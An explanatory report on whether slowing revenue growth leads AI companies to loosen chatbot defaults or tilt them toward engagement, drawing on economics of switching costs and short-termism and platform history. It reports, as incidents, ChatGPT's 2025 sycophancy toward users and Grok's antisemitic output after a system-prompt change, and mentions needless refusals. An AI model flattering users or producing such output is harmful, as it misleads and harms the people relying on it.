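# Does slowing revenue growth predict changes in how an AI company's models behave by default?

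## What is the hypothesis, and what does it predict?

The *default behaviour* of an AI model is what it does when neither its user nor a developer has asked for anything different. This includes its tone, what it refuses, how readily it agrees and how it ends a reply. The companies that make chatbots, chiefly OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), choose these defaults and can change them at any time. Few companies have grown as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both kept growing by more than 100% well after their sales had reached several billion dollars, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*.

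No company's revenue grows quickly forever, and some observers expect chatbots to change when growth slows. The *slowdown hypothesis* is that a company then loosens its chatbots' rules and defaults, or changes them to favor engagement. *Engagement* means how often, how long and how regularly people use a product.

Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), a column for OpenAI's tenth anniversary, comes closest to stating the hypothesis in print. The column, which discloses that its writer's partner works at Anthropic, argued that OpenAI had shifted its attention to ordinary business risks during 2025, and that arguments for growth and engagement were increasingly prevailing inside the company. But it groups slower revenue growth with falling engagement and a rival's gains, and a test of the hypothesis has to separate these causes.

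### How a company sets a default

Training mostly determines how a model behaves by default. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the developers' system scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some of the scores usually come from a *reward model*, which developers have trained to score replies. OpenAI scores replies for correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its written rules and whether users like them, and the weight it gives each criterion shapes the model's character.

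Before a launch the company also runs an *A/B test*, in which it gives two versions of the product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A desire for more engagement can therefore affect the model in at least two ways, through the scores during training or through the decision about which candidate to launch.

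A company can change a model's default behavior more quickly through the system prompt, the instructions it places before each conversation. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. Restoring the older model took about another day.

A *behavioural specification* is a company's published statement of how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A *usage policy* covers what customers may do with a model. A company could ban a kind of political campaigning in its usage policy without changing the model's answers about politics. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) divides the specification into hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, and defaults, which a user or developer can.

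Written rules and actual behaviour come apart for reasons that need no bad faith. OpenAI lists four:

- The text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, so training lags behind it.
- Training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident.
- No training process covers every situation that real users produce.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then go astray somewhere new.

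*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measures the gap for OpenAI's own models, using 596 short test conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies from one to seven, and only a six or seven counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The absolute figures call for some caution because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases arise, and the older models were graded against rules that OpenAI had revised since training them. Still, even the best model failed on about one in nine of these prompts, which were everyday requests with no trickery in them.

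Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that a developer could respond to public pressure by rewriting its specification without changing the model. A model's behaviour can also change when the published rules do not. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. A study of default behaviour therefore has to measure models' replies as well as changes to published rules, which show only what companies say they intend.

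### The claim in a form that could fail

If a company's revenue is R₁ in one quarter and R₂ in the next, its growth rate is R₂/R₁ − 1. A slowdown is a lasting fall in that rate, which can happen while revenue is still rising. *Growth stage* means where a company stands on its growth curve, judged by the change in its growth rate and not by its size. By this definition, Anthropic was slowing in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue rose about 45%, a rate that would more than quadruple quarterly revenue in a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called this "not good growth" because earlier quarters had been so much better.

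The hypothesis is that a lasting fall in the revenue growth rate causes a change in the specification, or in measured defaults, toward permissiveness or engagement. A change that staff had settled on before anyone saw growth weaken does not support the hypothesis.

Companies also loosen rules when business is good, so loosening after a slowdown doesn't by itself support the hypothesis. For example, OpenAI revised its Model Spec in the name of intellectual freedom in early 2025, while its revenue was climbing steeply. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it credited outside feedback and its own research. The hypothesis predicts more loosening or tilting after a slowdown than the same company showed before it, or than faster-growing companies showed over the same months.

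Executives see internal forecasts long before the public sees a flat quarter, so the relevant date is when they learned of the slowdown. But a defender of the hypothesis could then explain away any change in model behavior that came too early to fit by claiming that managers saw the slowdown coming. That explanation should be accepted only if a memo, a missed target or testimony shows when they learned of it.

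### Growth of what?

Revenue, users and time spent can move in different directions, as they have at OpenAI. The Information reported in mid-2025 that the company had just passed $10 billion in annualised revenue, and by September 2026 OpenAI said it was on track to exceed $40 billion. But ChatGPT's usage had flattened after the summer of 2025, according to Platformer. In July 2026 it was only nearing a billion weekly users, seven months later than planned, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026), citing The Information. Individual users still turned to ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, as time went on, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

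OpenAI's user growth was slowing in early 2026, but its revenue growth apparently didn't slow until the autumn, when annualised revenue stayed near $50 billion for two months. The choice of measure matters because a company can respond to each kind of shortfall differently. If it is short of users or of their time, it has a reason to make its chatbot more appealing or habit-forming. If it is short of revenue, it can raise prices, sell advertising or seek business customers, all without changing how the model behaves by default. This report asks about revenue growth, so the effects of user numbers and time spent need to be tested separately.

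Revenue is also hard to measure from outside. Most public figures are for *annualised revenue*, also called run rate, which extends recent revenue to twelve months. It is not a standard accounting figure, and companies choose how to calculate it. Anthropic adds 13 times its last 28 days of usage-based sales to 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to explain its own method, and that the period used can be as short as a single day.

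Annualising revenue from a short period exaggerates one-off events. In another post, Willison (2026) relayed an anonymous report that one client spent $500 million on Claude in a single month after failing to cap its employees' use. Multiplied by twelve, that spending would add $6 billion to annualised revenue, when Anthropic's total was about $47 billion. Seasonality also distorts the figure, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that AI use falls in summer.

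Companies also count revenue differently, which complicates comparisons between them. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI books only its own share of some such sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) puts the effect at 6 to 10% of Anthropic's figure, too little to explain its $25 billion lead over OpenAI at the time. A consistent difference in method matters little when tracking one company over time, but it matters more if the share of sales through cloud partners changes.

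The figures may still be accurate. Willison argues that Anthropic published them while raising money, when lying to investors would be securities fraud. A growing company's run rate is also normally higher than its revenue for the past year. In *Why Tech ‘Run Rates’ Should Raise Eyebrows*, Wingfield recalls that the office-rental company WeWork advertised a run rate of $2.4 billion at the end of 2018, when its actual revenue for the year was $1.8 billion.

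The slowdown hypothesis has a more specific problem. A slowdown is a fall in the growth rate, and small errors in revenue figures can cause large errors in measuring it. For example, a hypothetical company whose true annualised revenue goes from $40 billion to $44 billion to $48.4 billion grows by 10% each time. If only the middle figure is overstated by 5%, growth appears to fall from 15.5% to 4.8%. Accounts that follow standard accounting rules are much better evidence. Anthropic has had to publish them since it filed to sell shares in October 2026, but OpenAI has not had to because it is still private.

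### Permissive is one thing, sticky another

This report distinguishes three kinds of change in a model's default behavior. *Loosening* permits content or conduct that the company previously refused or discouraged. *Tightening* forbids or discourages content or conduct that it previously allowed. An *engagement tilt* makes a model more likely to prolong use or bring people back, whether or not that benefits them. For example, making a tutor more likely to coax students back to finish a course is an engagement tilt, even if finishing helps them.

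A company can loosen its models' defaults without making them exploit users or prolong conversations, and it can do the second without the first, though critics often treat the two as the same. In one example in OpenAI's specification, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides the plan without first asking the user to justify the venture ethically, as the disapproved reply does. A company that switched to the approved reply would have loosened its default and treated the user as an adult, and it is hard to see how that would exploit anyone or keep them chatting longer. OpenAI's "adult mode" for sexual content, announced for early 2026, is a harder case because it loosens a rule but may also encourage dependence. Platformer accepts that adults should be free to use chatbots this way but worries that lonely subscribers will come to depend on them.

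A model's default behavior can also change without any change to the company's written rules. ChatGPT became markedly more sycophantic in April 2025, though OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged *sycophancy*, which is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants who talked with sycophantic models rated the replies more highly and were more inclined to return, which is a reason to class such a change as an engagement tilt. The study measured only the intention to return after brief contact, so the effect over months of use may differ.

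A flattering reply also doesn't establish the company's motive, because the flattery could be either deliberate or a side effect of training. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users were convinced companies build in flattery on purpose to hold their attention, while others thought it was a side effect of training on human ratings.

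A company can even tighten its guardrails while trying to make more money. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes changes that users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented companions, rebelled against: ads everywhere, limits on use, and more frustrating guardrails.

### Four rival explanations

**The revenue model.** On this view, how a company earns its money matters, not how fast it grows. Selling ads rewards a company for holding users' attention, whereas selling software to businesses rewards it for getting their work done. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the week it began testing ads, argued this in a New York Times essay that DT Next ran in India as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She expects the first ads to respect OpenAI's promise that they will not influence answers.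 But she fears that later versions won't, because a business that runs on ads will give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules", and she sees Facebook's broken privacy promises as the precedent. A company may also turn to advertising because its growth has slowed, in which case the slowdown acts through the revenue model. The two explanations therefore compete only where a company adopts ads while still growing fast, or slows without adopting them.

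**Competition** pushes companies to change at every stage, and does so strongly where *switching costs* are low, meaning what a user loses in time, data, habit or money by moving to a rival. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in December 2025 after Gemini had grown from 450 million to 650 million monthly users in three months, and he prioritized improvements to ChatGPT over work on ads. An OpenAI executive also said that the video app Sora had launched with weaker copyright protections than rights holders expected because this made it more competitive, which is direct evidence of motive. But ChatGPT's usage had already flattened by then, so the slowdown hypothesis could also explain the same episode. A related view is that the pressure comes from investors rather than rivals. Prospect's *Chatbots may not keep getting better* argues that enormous valuations oblige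 chatbot makers to show rising engagement, which they would have to do even without a bad quarter.

Lawsuits, regulators and public offerings may instead push companies to tighten their models' defaults. OpenAI faces wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT, and one of the three goals of its Model Spec is to keep the company's "license to operate". In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office, as Chan notes. A public offering brings new owners and closer scrutiny. In the filing for its offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against a public benefit. There is less direct evidence that liability changes defaults. Olson (2025), in *AI’s Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, describes firms that dropped chatbots over liability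 worries, but that is a different decision from rewriting a chatbot's defaults. A public offering may also work against tightening, since The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* predicts that one would increase the pressure for fast revenue growth.

The companies may be roughly right that default behavior changes because of better models and user feedback. OpenAI attributes most revisions of the Model Spec to public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in wider safety policy, and new capabilities or products. A crude model has to refuse whole topics because it cannot tell a nurse from a poisoner, while a better one can answer the nurse. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 handled prompts about suicide and self-harm better while also refusing fewer harmless requests, and needless refusals were what users had complained about most to Altman.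 The explanation is weakest where it relies on feedback, because the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added to training before the April 2025 update were also user feedback, and by OpenAI's own assessment they probably amplified the model's flattery.

| Explanation | Fast-growing company | Slowing company | Company about to sell shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown hypothesis | Little loosening or tilt | More of both, after the slowdown | More of both if growth has slowed |
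| Revenue model | Tilt if it lives on advertising, little otherwise | The same, unless it changes how it earns | The same |
| Competition | Loosening or tilt when a rival gains | The same, with nothing added by its own slowdown | The same |
| Legal exposure | Tightening after suits or new rules | The same, whatever its growth | The strongest tightening |
| Better models and feedback | Changes in both directions, around model releases | The same | The same |

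Slowing companies are the worst cases for separating these explanations, though they get the most attention. If an ad-funded chatbot becomes more ingratiating after a flat quarter while its maker faces a strong rival, the change fits the first three rows equally well. Fast-growing companies are more informative because the slowdown hypothesis predicts no change there, while the competition and advertising explanations predict one. The last column is less help because share sales have not come at random. Anthropic went public in November 2026, straight after a slower quarter, and OpenAI, whose revenue is flat, plans to follow in 2027. Since slow growth and a share sale overlap at both companies, only the direction of any change can distinguish the looser behavior expected from slow growth from the tighter behavior expected of a company defending its prospectus.

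## Why might slower growth lead a company to treat its users differently?

A company whose annual growth falls from 60% to 40% is still doing very well, so the slowdown hypothesis needs a reason why managers would want to change anything. Economists have offered two kinds of reason. One concerns the balance between a company's existing customers and those it still hopes to win, and the other concerns its shareholders.

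### Old customers and new ones

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) begins with two identical sellers, one customer and two periods. Suppose serving the customer costs a seller $10 each time, and switching sellers costs the customer $3 in trouble. In the second period, the current seller can charge just under $13, because a rival's best offer is $10 and the customer would also bear the $3 switching cost. Both sellers foresee this, so they compete for the customer in the first period until the price falls to $7. The customer pays $20 in total, the same as if switching were free, so in this simplest case the early discount fully offsets the later markup. Farrell and Klemperer add that a seller can exploit captive customers through low quality as well as high prices, and low quality is the form that matters for a chatbot.

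Growth matters when a company has to offer everybody the same thing, because anything it does to get more out of existing customers also puts off new ones. Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, describes a choice between a low price that captures market share and a high price that harvests profits from captive customers. In one model of this choice (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992), the company sets a price between the two, and that price is higher when the market grows more slowly.

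A small example shows the logic. A company has 100 existing users. Let *d* stand for degradation, meaning anything that raises revenue per user while making the product worse, such as more advertising. Each user brings in 1 + d. Newcomers notice the degradation and some stay away, so G(1 − d) of them join, where G is the number who would have joined an undegraded product. Existing users put up with it as long as d is no greater than their switching cost. Total revenue is then

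(1 + d)(100 + G(1 − d)) = 100 + G + 100d − Gd²

The company gains 100d from its existing users and loses Gd² on newcomers, because the extra revenue from those who join doesn't make up for the revenue lost from those who stay away. Revenue peaks at d = 50/G, if existing users will tolerate that much.

| Potential newcomers (G) | Switching cost | Best d | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 408 |
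| 100 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 225 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 408 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 216 |

The managers are equally greedy in every row. With 300 potential newcomers, degrading the product to d = 0.5 would cut revenue from 400 to 375. With 100, it would raise revenue from 200 to 225.

Switching costs matter at least as much as growth here. If they are 0.2, the company reaches the limit of what users will tolerate once G falls to 250, and any further slowdown changes nothing. If they are 0.1, the best d is 0.1 for every G up to 500. So if people can easily leave a chatbot, the harvesting argument implies that a slowdown will have little effect on how the company treats them.

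It is unclear how captive chatbot users are, but people stay with products they could easily leave. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study by Shum in which households buying breakfast cereal behaved as though switching brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Procrastination also keeps customers captive, and a monthly chatbot subscription is easy to forget about. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) predicts that people who keep putting off switching providers put little pressure on prices once they have signed up.

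The example also assumes that newcomers dislike the change. This is reasonable for ads, higher prices or a cheaper and worse model, but doubtful for sycophancy, since people in experiments rated flattering replies more highly. If the number joining is G(1 + d) instead of G(1 − d), revenue rises with d at every value of G. A company would then flatter its users whether it was growing quickly or slowly, and would stop only for reasons the example leaves out, such as a lawsuit or users eventually tiring of it. The same applies to loosening restrictions when this attracts adults who were annoyed by refusals. The harvesting argument therefore supports the slowdown hypothesis much more strongly for changes that users can see and resent than for an engagement tilt that they enjoy.

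Some of the better evidence for harvesting comes from supermarkets. Chevalier and Scharfstein, whose work Farrell and Klemperer summarise, found that during recessions the chains with the tightest finances raised their prices relative to other chains. Campello and Fluck later found larger effects in industries where customers face higher switching costs, as the theory predicts. But the trigger in these studies was a shortage of cash. A company short of cash cares less about customers it might win in three years, whereas a company that is only growing more slowly may have plenty of money and good reason to be patient. Theorists also disagree about whether switching costs make sellers harsher. *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, by Arie and Grieco, identifies a short-term effect that can push prices down.

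### Platform decay

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow named the popular version of this argument "enshittification". His essay *Tiktok's enshittification*, published on his blog Pluralistic in January 2023, describes platforms that are good to their users at first. Once the users are captive, the platforms make things worse for them to please business customers such as advertisers and sellers. Once those customers are captive too, the platforms take the value back for their shareholders. Doctorow notes that the strategy works only "in measured amounts", because even the most captive user has a breaking point. In the worked example, that breaking point is the switching cost.

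Doctorow's account differs from the textbook one partly because it covers platforms that can treat each user differently. In *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, Doctorow (2024) uses the word "twiddling" for a platform's ability to change prices, rankings and recommendations from moment to moment and user by user. He says Uber raises its offers to drivers who turn down rides, then lowers them once the drivers become less choosy. A company that can do this no longer has to compromise between old customers and new ones. Whatever its growth rate, it can court new customers while degrading the product for existing ones as far as their switching costs allow. Farrell and Klemperer reach the same result for sellers who can charge the two groups separately. A chatbot with the same defaults for every user is closer to the textbook case, while one that adapts to what it remembers about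 each user is closer to Uber. For the second kind, the harvesting argument doesn't predict that slower growth will change how the company treats its users.

Doctorow's 2024 essay also explains the timing differently. It says that executives always took as much from users as they could, but were once held back by competition, regulation, users' ability to block or modify what they disliked, and employees who refused to make the product worse. Mergers, lobbying, intellectual-property law and mass layoffs then weakened all four constraints. Doctorow does not list slower growth among the causes. If he is right, a slow-growing company would still treat its users well if it had strong rivals and staff who could easily find other work, while a monopolist would treat them badly even during fast growth.

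Doctorow gave growth a larger role in his later statements. *Cory Doctorow on how we lost the internet* (Edge, 2025) reports a talk in which he tied the decline of Google's search results to a plateau in the growth of search. With 90% of the world's searches, the company had few new searchers left to win. In an interview for Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble*, he called saturation a "ticking bomb" because investors sooner or later start to worry that they own a mature company rather than a growing one. This claim is about shareholders, and it needs a different argument from the one about captive users.

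### What slower growth costs shareholders

Salon (2026) published a blunt version of that argument. A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so when growth stops, investors revalue the shares at a small fraction of their former price, and executives whose pay comes in shares lose with everyone else. The simplest formula for valuing a growing company shows how large the loss can be:

value = cash flow / (r − g)

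Here the cash flow is next year's, r is the annual return that investors require, and g is the rate at which they expect the cash flow to grow forever. If r is 12% and g is 8%, the company is worth 25 times its cash flow. If investors lower g to 6%, its value falls by a third, to 16.7 times its cash flow, even if it has lost no customers and investors still expect it to grow every year.

The formula doesn't work when g is above r, so it cannot value a company that is doubling in size. But investors lose more from a disappointment when they expected the company to double. Suppose they expect this year's cash flow to double next year and then grow at 4% forever. At the same 12%, the company is worth 25 times this year's cash flow. If cash flow grows by only 4% next year as well, the company is worth 13 times this year's cash flow, a loss of nearly half its value.

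Uncertainty about growth can also raise a company's valuation. If long-run growth is equally likely to be 4% or 8%, the company is worth 18.75 times next year's cash flow on average, compared with 16.7 times if growth is certain to be 6%. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), a column on research by Pastor and Veronesi, concludes that the price-to-earnings ratios of AI companies will fall as the economic importance of AI becomes clearer. This makes the slowdown hypothesis harder to test, because investors could mark down an AI company that hasn't slowed, and its managers would feel the same pressure as if it had.

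### Why managers boost results that investors see through

A falling share price may not lead managers to make foolish decisions. If investors are rational, they will notice when a company makes this quarter's results look better at the expense of later ones, and will value its shares less. Michael Jensen, a leading finance scholar of the 1980s, argued along these lines that managers go wrong when they care too little about the share price.

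Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may sacrifice future earnings to raise current ones even when investors aren't fooled. In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by cutting back on customer service that would have kept clients loyal. Investors can't see when a manager has done this, but they know that managers do it, so they discount every company's earnings. A manager who refrains gets the same discount and looks worse than the others, so they all do it.

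The model says how far the borrowing goes. Let π be the fraction of their shares that managers will sell at today's price, and α the weight that investors give to current earnings when they forecast future ones. Managers keep borrowing until the last dollar they gain this year costs the company

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

dollars next year. With r at 12%, managers who sell no shares stop at $1.12, which is the efficient point. Managers who sell a fifth of their shares, when α is 0.3, go on until the last dollar costs $2.10. The sale need not be literal. Stein treats the risk of a takeover, or a need to raise money by issuing new shares, as having the same effect as a higher π.

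Changing a chatbot's defaults fits this description of borrowing well. If a company gives more weight to users' immediate approval when it trains a model, outsiders will see more use this quarter, but they cannot see the trust the company may lose later. Stein applies his model to markets with switching costs, where a company can invest in market share by keeping its prices down, so a myopic company sets them too high.

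However, Stein's model has no term for a slowdown, so slower growth matters only if it raises π or α. It could raise π by leaving the company in greater need of investors' money. It could also accompany a higher α, because companies tend to slow as they mature, and a mature company's current results are a better guide to its future. Stein expects start-ups to feel less pressure for this reason, since their prospects may depend on a product that doesn't exist yet. In the example above, an α of zero lowers the figure from $2.10 to $1.40. But investors do use a young AI company's revenue growth to forecast its future, so its managers have the same reason to inflate that growth.

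*Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) comes closer to the hypothesis. In the paper's model, a company can put its effort into growing sales or into improving its profit margin, the profit on each sale. If investors think it is pursuing growth, they judge it mainly on growth, which makes growth the safer choice for managers. As the market fills up, the company should move gradually toward margins, but any shift of effort would disappoint investors on the measure they are watching. It therefore pursues growth for too long, then switches abruptly and puts too much effort into margins. The paper's example is Amazon, where Jeff Bezos described four years of "single-minded focus on growth" followed by just under two years spent almost entirely on cutting costs.

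If this is right, a slowdown should affect users in two stages. At first the company would try harder to grow, for instance by making its product more habit-forming or by allowing uses it had previously refused. Ads, price rises and cheaper models would come later and all at once. A researcher who looked only at the quarter after a slowdown could miss the second stage.

### What executives say and what their companies do

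Executives report feeling the pressure Stein describes. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up some economic value to make their earnings smoother. The survey also asked about a worthwhile project that would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, at a company that analysts expected to earn $1.90 a share. If the company was on course for $2.00, and could start the project and still meet the forecast, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If it was on course for $1.90, so that the project meant missing the forecast, the average fell to 59%.

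Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and what people say in a survey may not match what they do at work. Still, the answers are unflattering, so respondents were probably not trying to look good. Of the 20 interviewees, 15 thought that every company would or should take real actions to reach its earnings target, within accounting rules and at a modest cost. They mostly meant delaying hiring, research, advertising and maintenance. Some actions involved customers, such as persuading them to place larger orders before the quarter ended.

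*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compares listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries, using records of 4,360 listed and 99,040 private companies from 2001 to 2011. The private companies invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. In an earlier version of the study, summarised in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, annual investment was nearly 10% of assets at the private companies and 4% at the listed ones.

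Listed and private companies differ in many ways, but two further results suggest that the share price causes the difference in responsiveness. The difference disappeared where share prices don't react to earnings news. Companies that went public without raising any new money, so that only their ownership changed, also invested less afterwards. The main exception was the largest tenth of listed companies, which responded to opportunities much more than the rest. This exception matters here because the big AI companies are closer in size to that tenth than to the typical company in the study.

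Going public also seems to change the work a company does. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed a share offering with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies might withdraw because they are weaker, so Bernstein used chance swings in the stock market during the two months after filing, which affect whether an offering goes ahead but have little to do with the company. After listing, companies produced about as many patents as before, but other inventors cited those patents around 40% less. Some of the best inventors left, and the companies bought more technology from outside.

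Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, come closer than the evidence above to showing harm to people who depend on a company. They matched American workplace injury records to earnings forecasts and found injury rates roughly 5 to 15% higher at companies that met or only just beat their forecast than at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. The first group also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending. One would expect this pattern if managers strained to reach a target and more workers were injured as a result. It also fits Stein's emphasis on what outsiders can't see, because quarterly reports don't show skipped safety briefings.

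*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), a study of airline safety, found that less profitable American carriers had more accidents and near misses, particularly the smaller carriers. The comparison with AI companies is limited because low profit differs from slow growth, and because an airline that cuts maintenance is saving money, while a chatbot maker that loosens a rule is usually trying to win users.

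When investors press a company for results, its customers may get a better or worse deal, depending on whether the company is short of sales or short of profit. Asker and colleagues mention a study by Roychowdhury in which companies discounted their products to lift sales and reach a forecast, and another by Baghai in which listed food retailers under short-term pressure raised their prices relative to private rivals.

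### Failing companies and successful ones

Some economists doubt that short-termism is a real problem. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Steven Kaplan (2018) notes that critics have accused American companies of it for decades. He argues that if they had been right in the 1980s, profits would have collapsed by now, but profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy. Asker and colleagues also report a dissenting result from Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan, who found no gain in productivity at American manufacturers after they left the stock market. If being listed had held these companies back, their productivity should have risen.

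Kaplan's argument is good against the claim that companies harm their own shareholders but much weaker against the claim that they harm their users. A company that successfully exploits captive customers will report high profits, possibly for decades, so the evidence that reassures Kaplan is also what we would expect to see if the harvesting argument were right.

Other research examines how organisations react to missing their own targets, with no stock market involved. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert and March, 1963) proposed that a company bases its aspirations on its own past results and those of comparable companies. Managers look for a remedy when the company falls short of these aspirations, and otherwise leave things alone. They start their search close to the problem and to what the company already does, and stop at the first remedy that seems good enough. *Performance, Aspirations,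 and Risky Organizational Change* (Greve, 1998) tested this idea and found that American radio stations were more likely to change their format, for instance from one kind of music to another, when their audience share fell below their aspirations.

A radio format is a fair analogy for a chatbot's default behaviour, because everyone gets it unless they go somewhere else. The idea that companies base their aspirations on past results fits the slowdown hypothesis. A company used to growing by 150% a year will regard 60% as a failure, even though most managers would welcome it. But the theory predicts only that a disappointed company will change something. A station that drops its format may find one that listeners like better, and a chatbot maker that misses a user target may respond by making its model more accurate.

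Threat-rigidity theory predicts nearly the opposite. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that organisations under threat take in less information, centralise control and fall back on what they know best. An AI company that responded this way would leave its models' defaults alone or return to older, more cautious ones. The two views may apply to different degrees of trouble, since a company might look for new approaches after missing a target but become rigid when its survival is in danger. A company whose revenue is still growing by tens of percent a year is in the first situation, unless its debts or spending commitments depend on faster growth.

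The finding that most challenges the hypothesis comes from a study of illegal conduct by large American manufacturers in the 1990s. *Why "Good" Firms Do Bad Things* (Mishina, Dykes, Block and Pollock, 2010) found that companies were more likely to break the law when they were outperforming their own aspirations or investors' expectations. Mishina and colleagues suggest that success makes managers overconfident and more willing to risk what they have gained, and also raises the standard they must meet next time.

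The study covers lawbreaking, which is very different from retuning a chatbot, in an industry that has little in common with AI. But if its result carries over, a company could loosen its defaults at the height of its growth, because its managers feel untouchable or fear a worse next quarter. The slowdown hypothesis involves a similar fear, but it predicts that the defaults change after growth slows.

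### From listed companies to AI companies

Most of this evidence comes from companies with published earnings and analysts' forecasts. The findings may still apply to OpenAI, which is private, and to Anthropic, which was private until November 2026. The comparison of private and listed companies by Asker and colleagues doesn't show that private ownership protects the users of companies like these. Before they matched private companies to listed ones, the median private company in their records had $1.2 million in assets, and such companies are often run by their owners, who answer to nobody else. They also cite a survey in which only about a tenth of large private companies had considered going public. A venture-funded company that plans to list has outside investors who expect to sell, so in Stein's terms its π is high. One executive told Graham and colleagues that private companies manage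 their earnings in the period before they go public.

AI companies also raise money from investors repeatedly, which is a separate source of pressure in Stein's model. A company that expects to sell shares soon has a reason to make its current results look good, most of all when growth has just weakened. The pressure therefore comes before each share sale, not every quarter as at a listed company, so a test should look for changes in the models' default behavior at those times.

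The parallel is weaker when investors are well informed, because Stein's result depends on investors not seeing what managers do. He notes that managers may have less need to impress well-informed backers, such as the banks inside Japanese industrial groups. Venture investors with a board seat can ask for retention figures and internal forecasts that ordinary shareholders don't see. But they are less likely to know how a reward model weighs flattery against accuracy, so their access only partly protects against the pressure to impress them.

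The other difference is in what companies sacrifice. The studies of listed companies mostly find that they cut investment, but the leading AI companies are spending heavily. If they give something up to secure the next funding round, it will have to be something else, and the research offers little evidence on whether that would be their users' interests, their safety work or their profits. Research on missed aspirations applies more easily to AI companies than research on earnings forecasts, since every company has internal targets whether or not its shares trade, but it doesn't establish which way a company's behavior would change.

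Investors may not all want looser defaults, either. They benefit from the company's growth, but they also bear its reputational and legal risks, and some of OpenAI's investors objected to adult content in ChatGPT. Those risks can lower the company's value, because investors demand a higher return from a company they see as riskier. In the valuation formula, raising r from 12% to 14% while g stays at 8% cuts the company's value by a third, as much as the fall in growth did.

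## What did earlier internet platforms do when their growth slowed?

Social networks, search engines and video sites have defaults too, such as the order of posts in a feed, the videos a site suggests next and the material it bans. Several platforms changed these defaults around the time their growth weakened. Leaks and lawsuits have since made some of their internal documents public, so researchers can compare executives' concerns with what they told users.

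### Facebook, 2018

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed, where users spent most of their time on the platform. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the feed would show more from friends and family and less from publishers, because research suggested that passive viewing was bad for people's well-being. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall as a result.

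Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported another reason, based on internal documents, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The Journal did not say how large the decline was.

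Facebook's revenue growth slowed only a little in 2017. Facebook (2018) reported that revenue grew 47% that year, compared with 54% in 2016, and that revenue in the last quarter was also 47% higher than a year earlier. User growth slowed more sharply. Quarterly growth in daily users fell from nearly 4% to 2.18%, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Time Spent Falls, Daily Users Decline In North America*, and Facebook had its first ever drop in daily users in the United States and Canada, from 185 million to 184 million.

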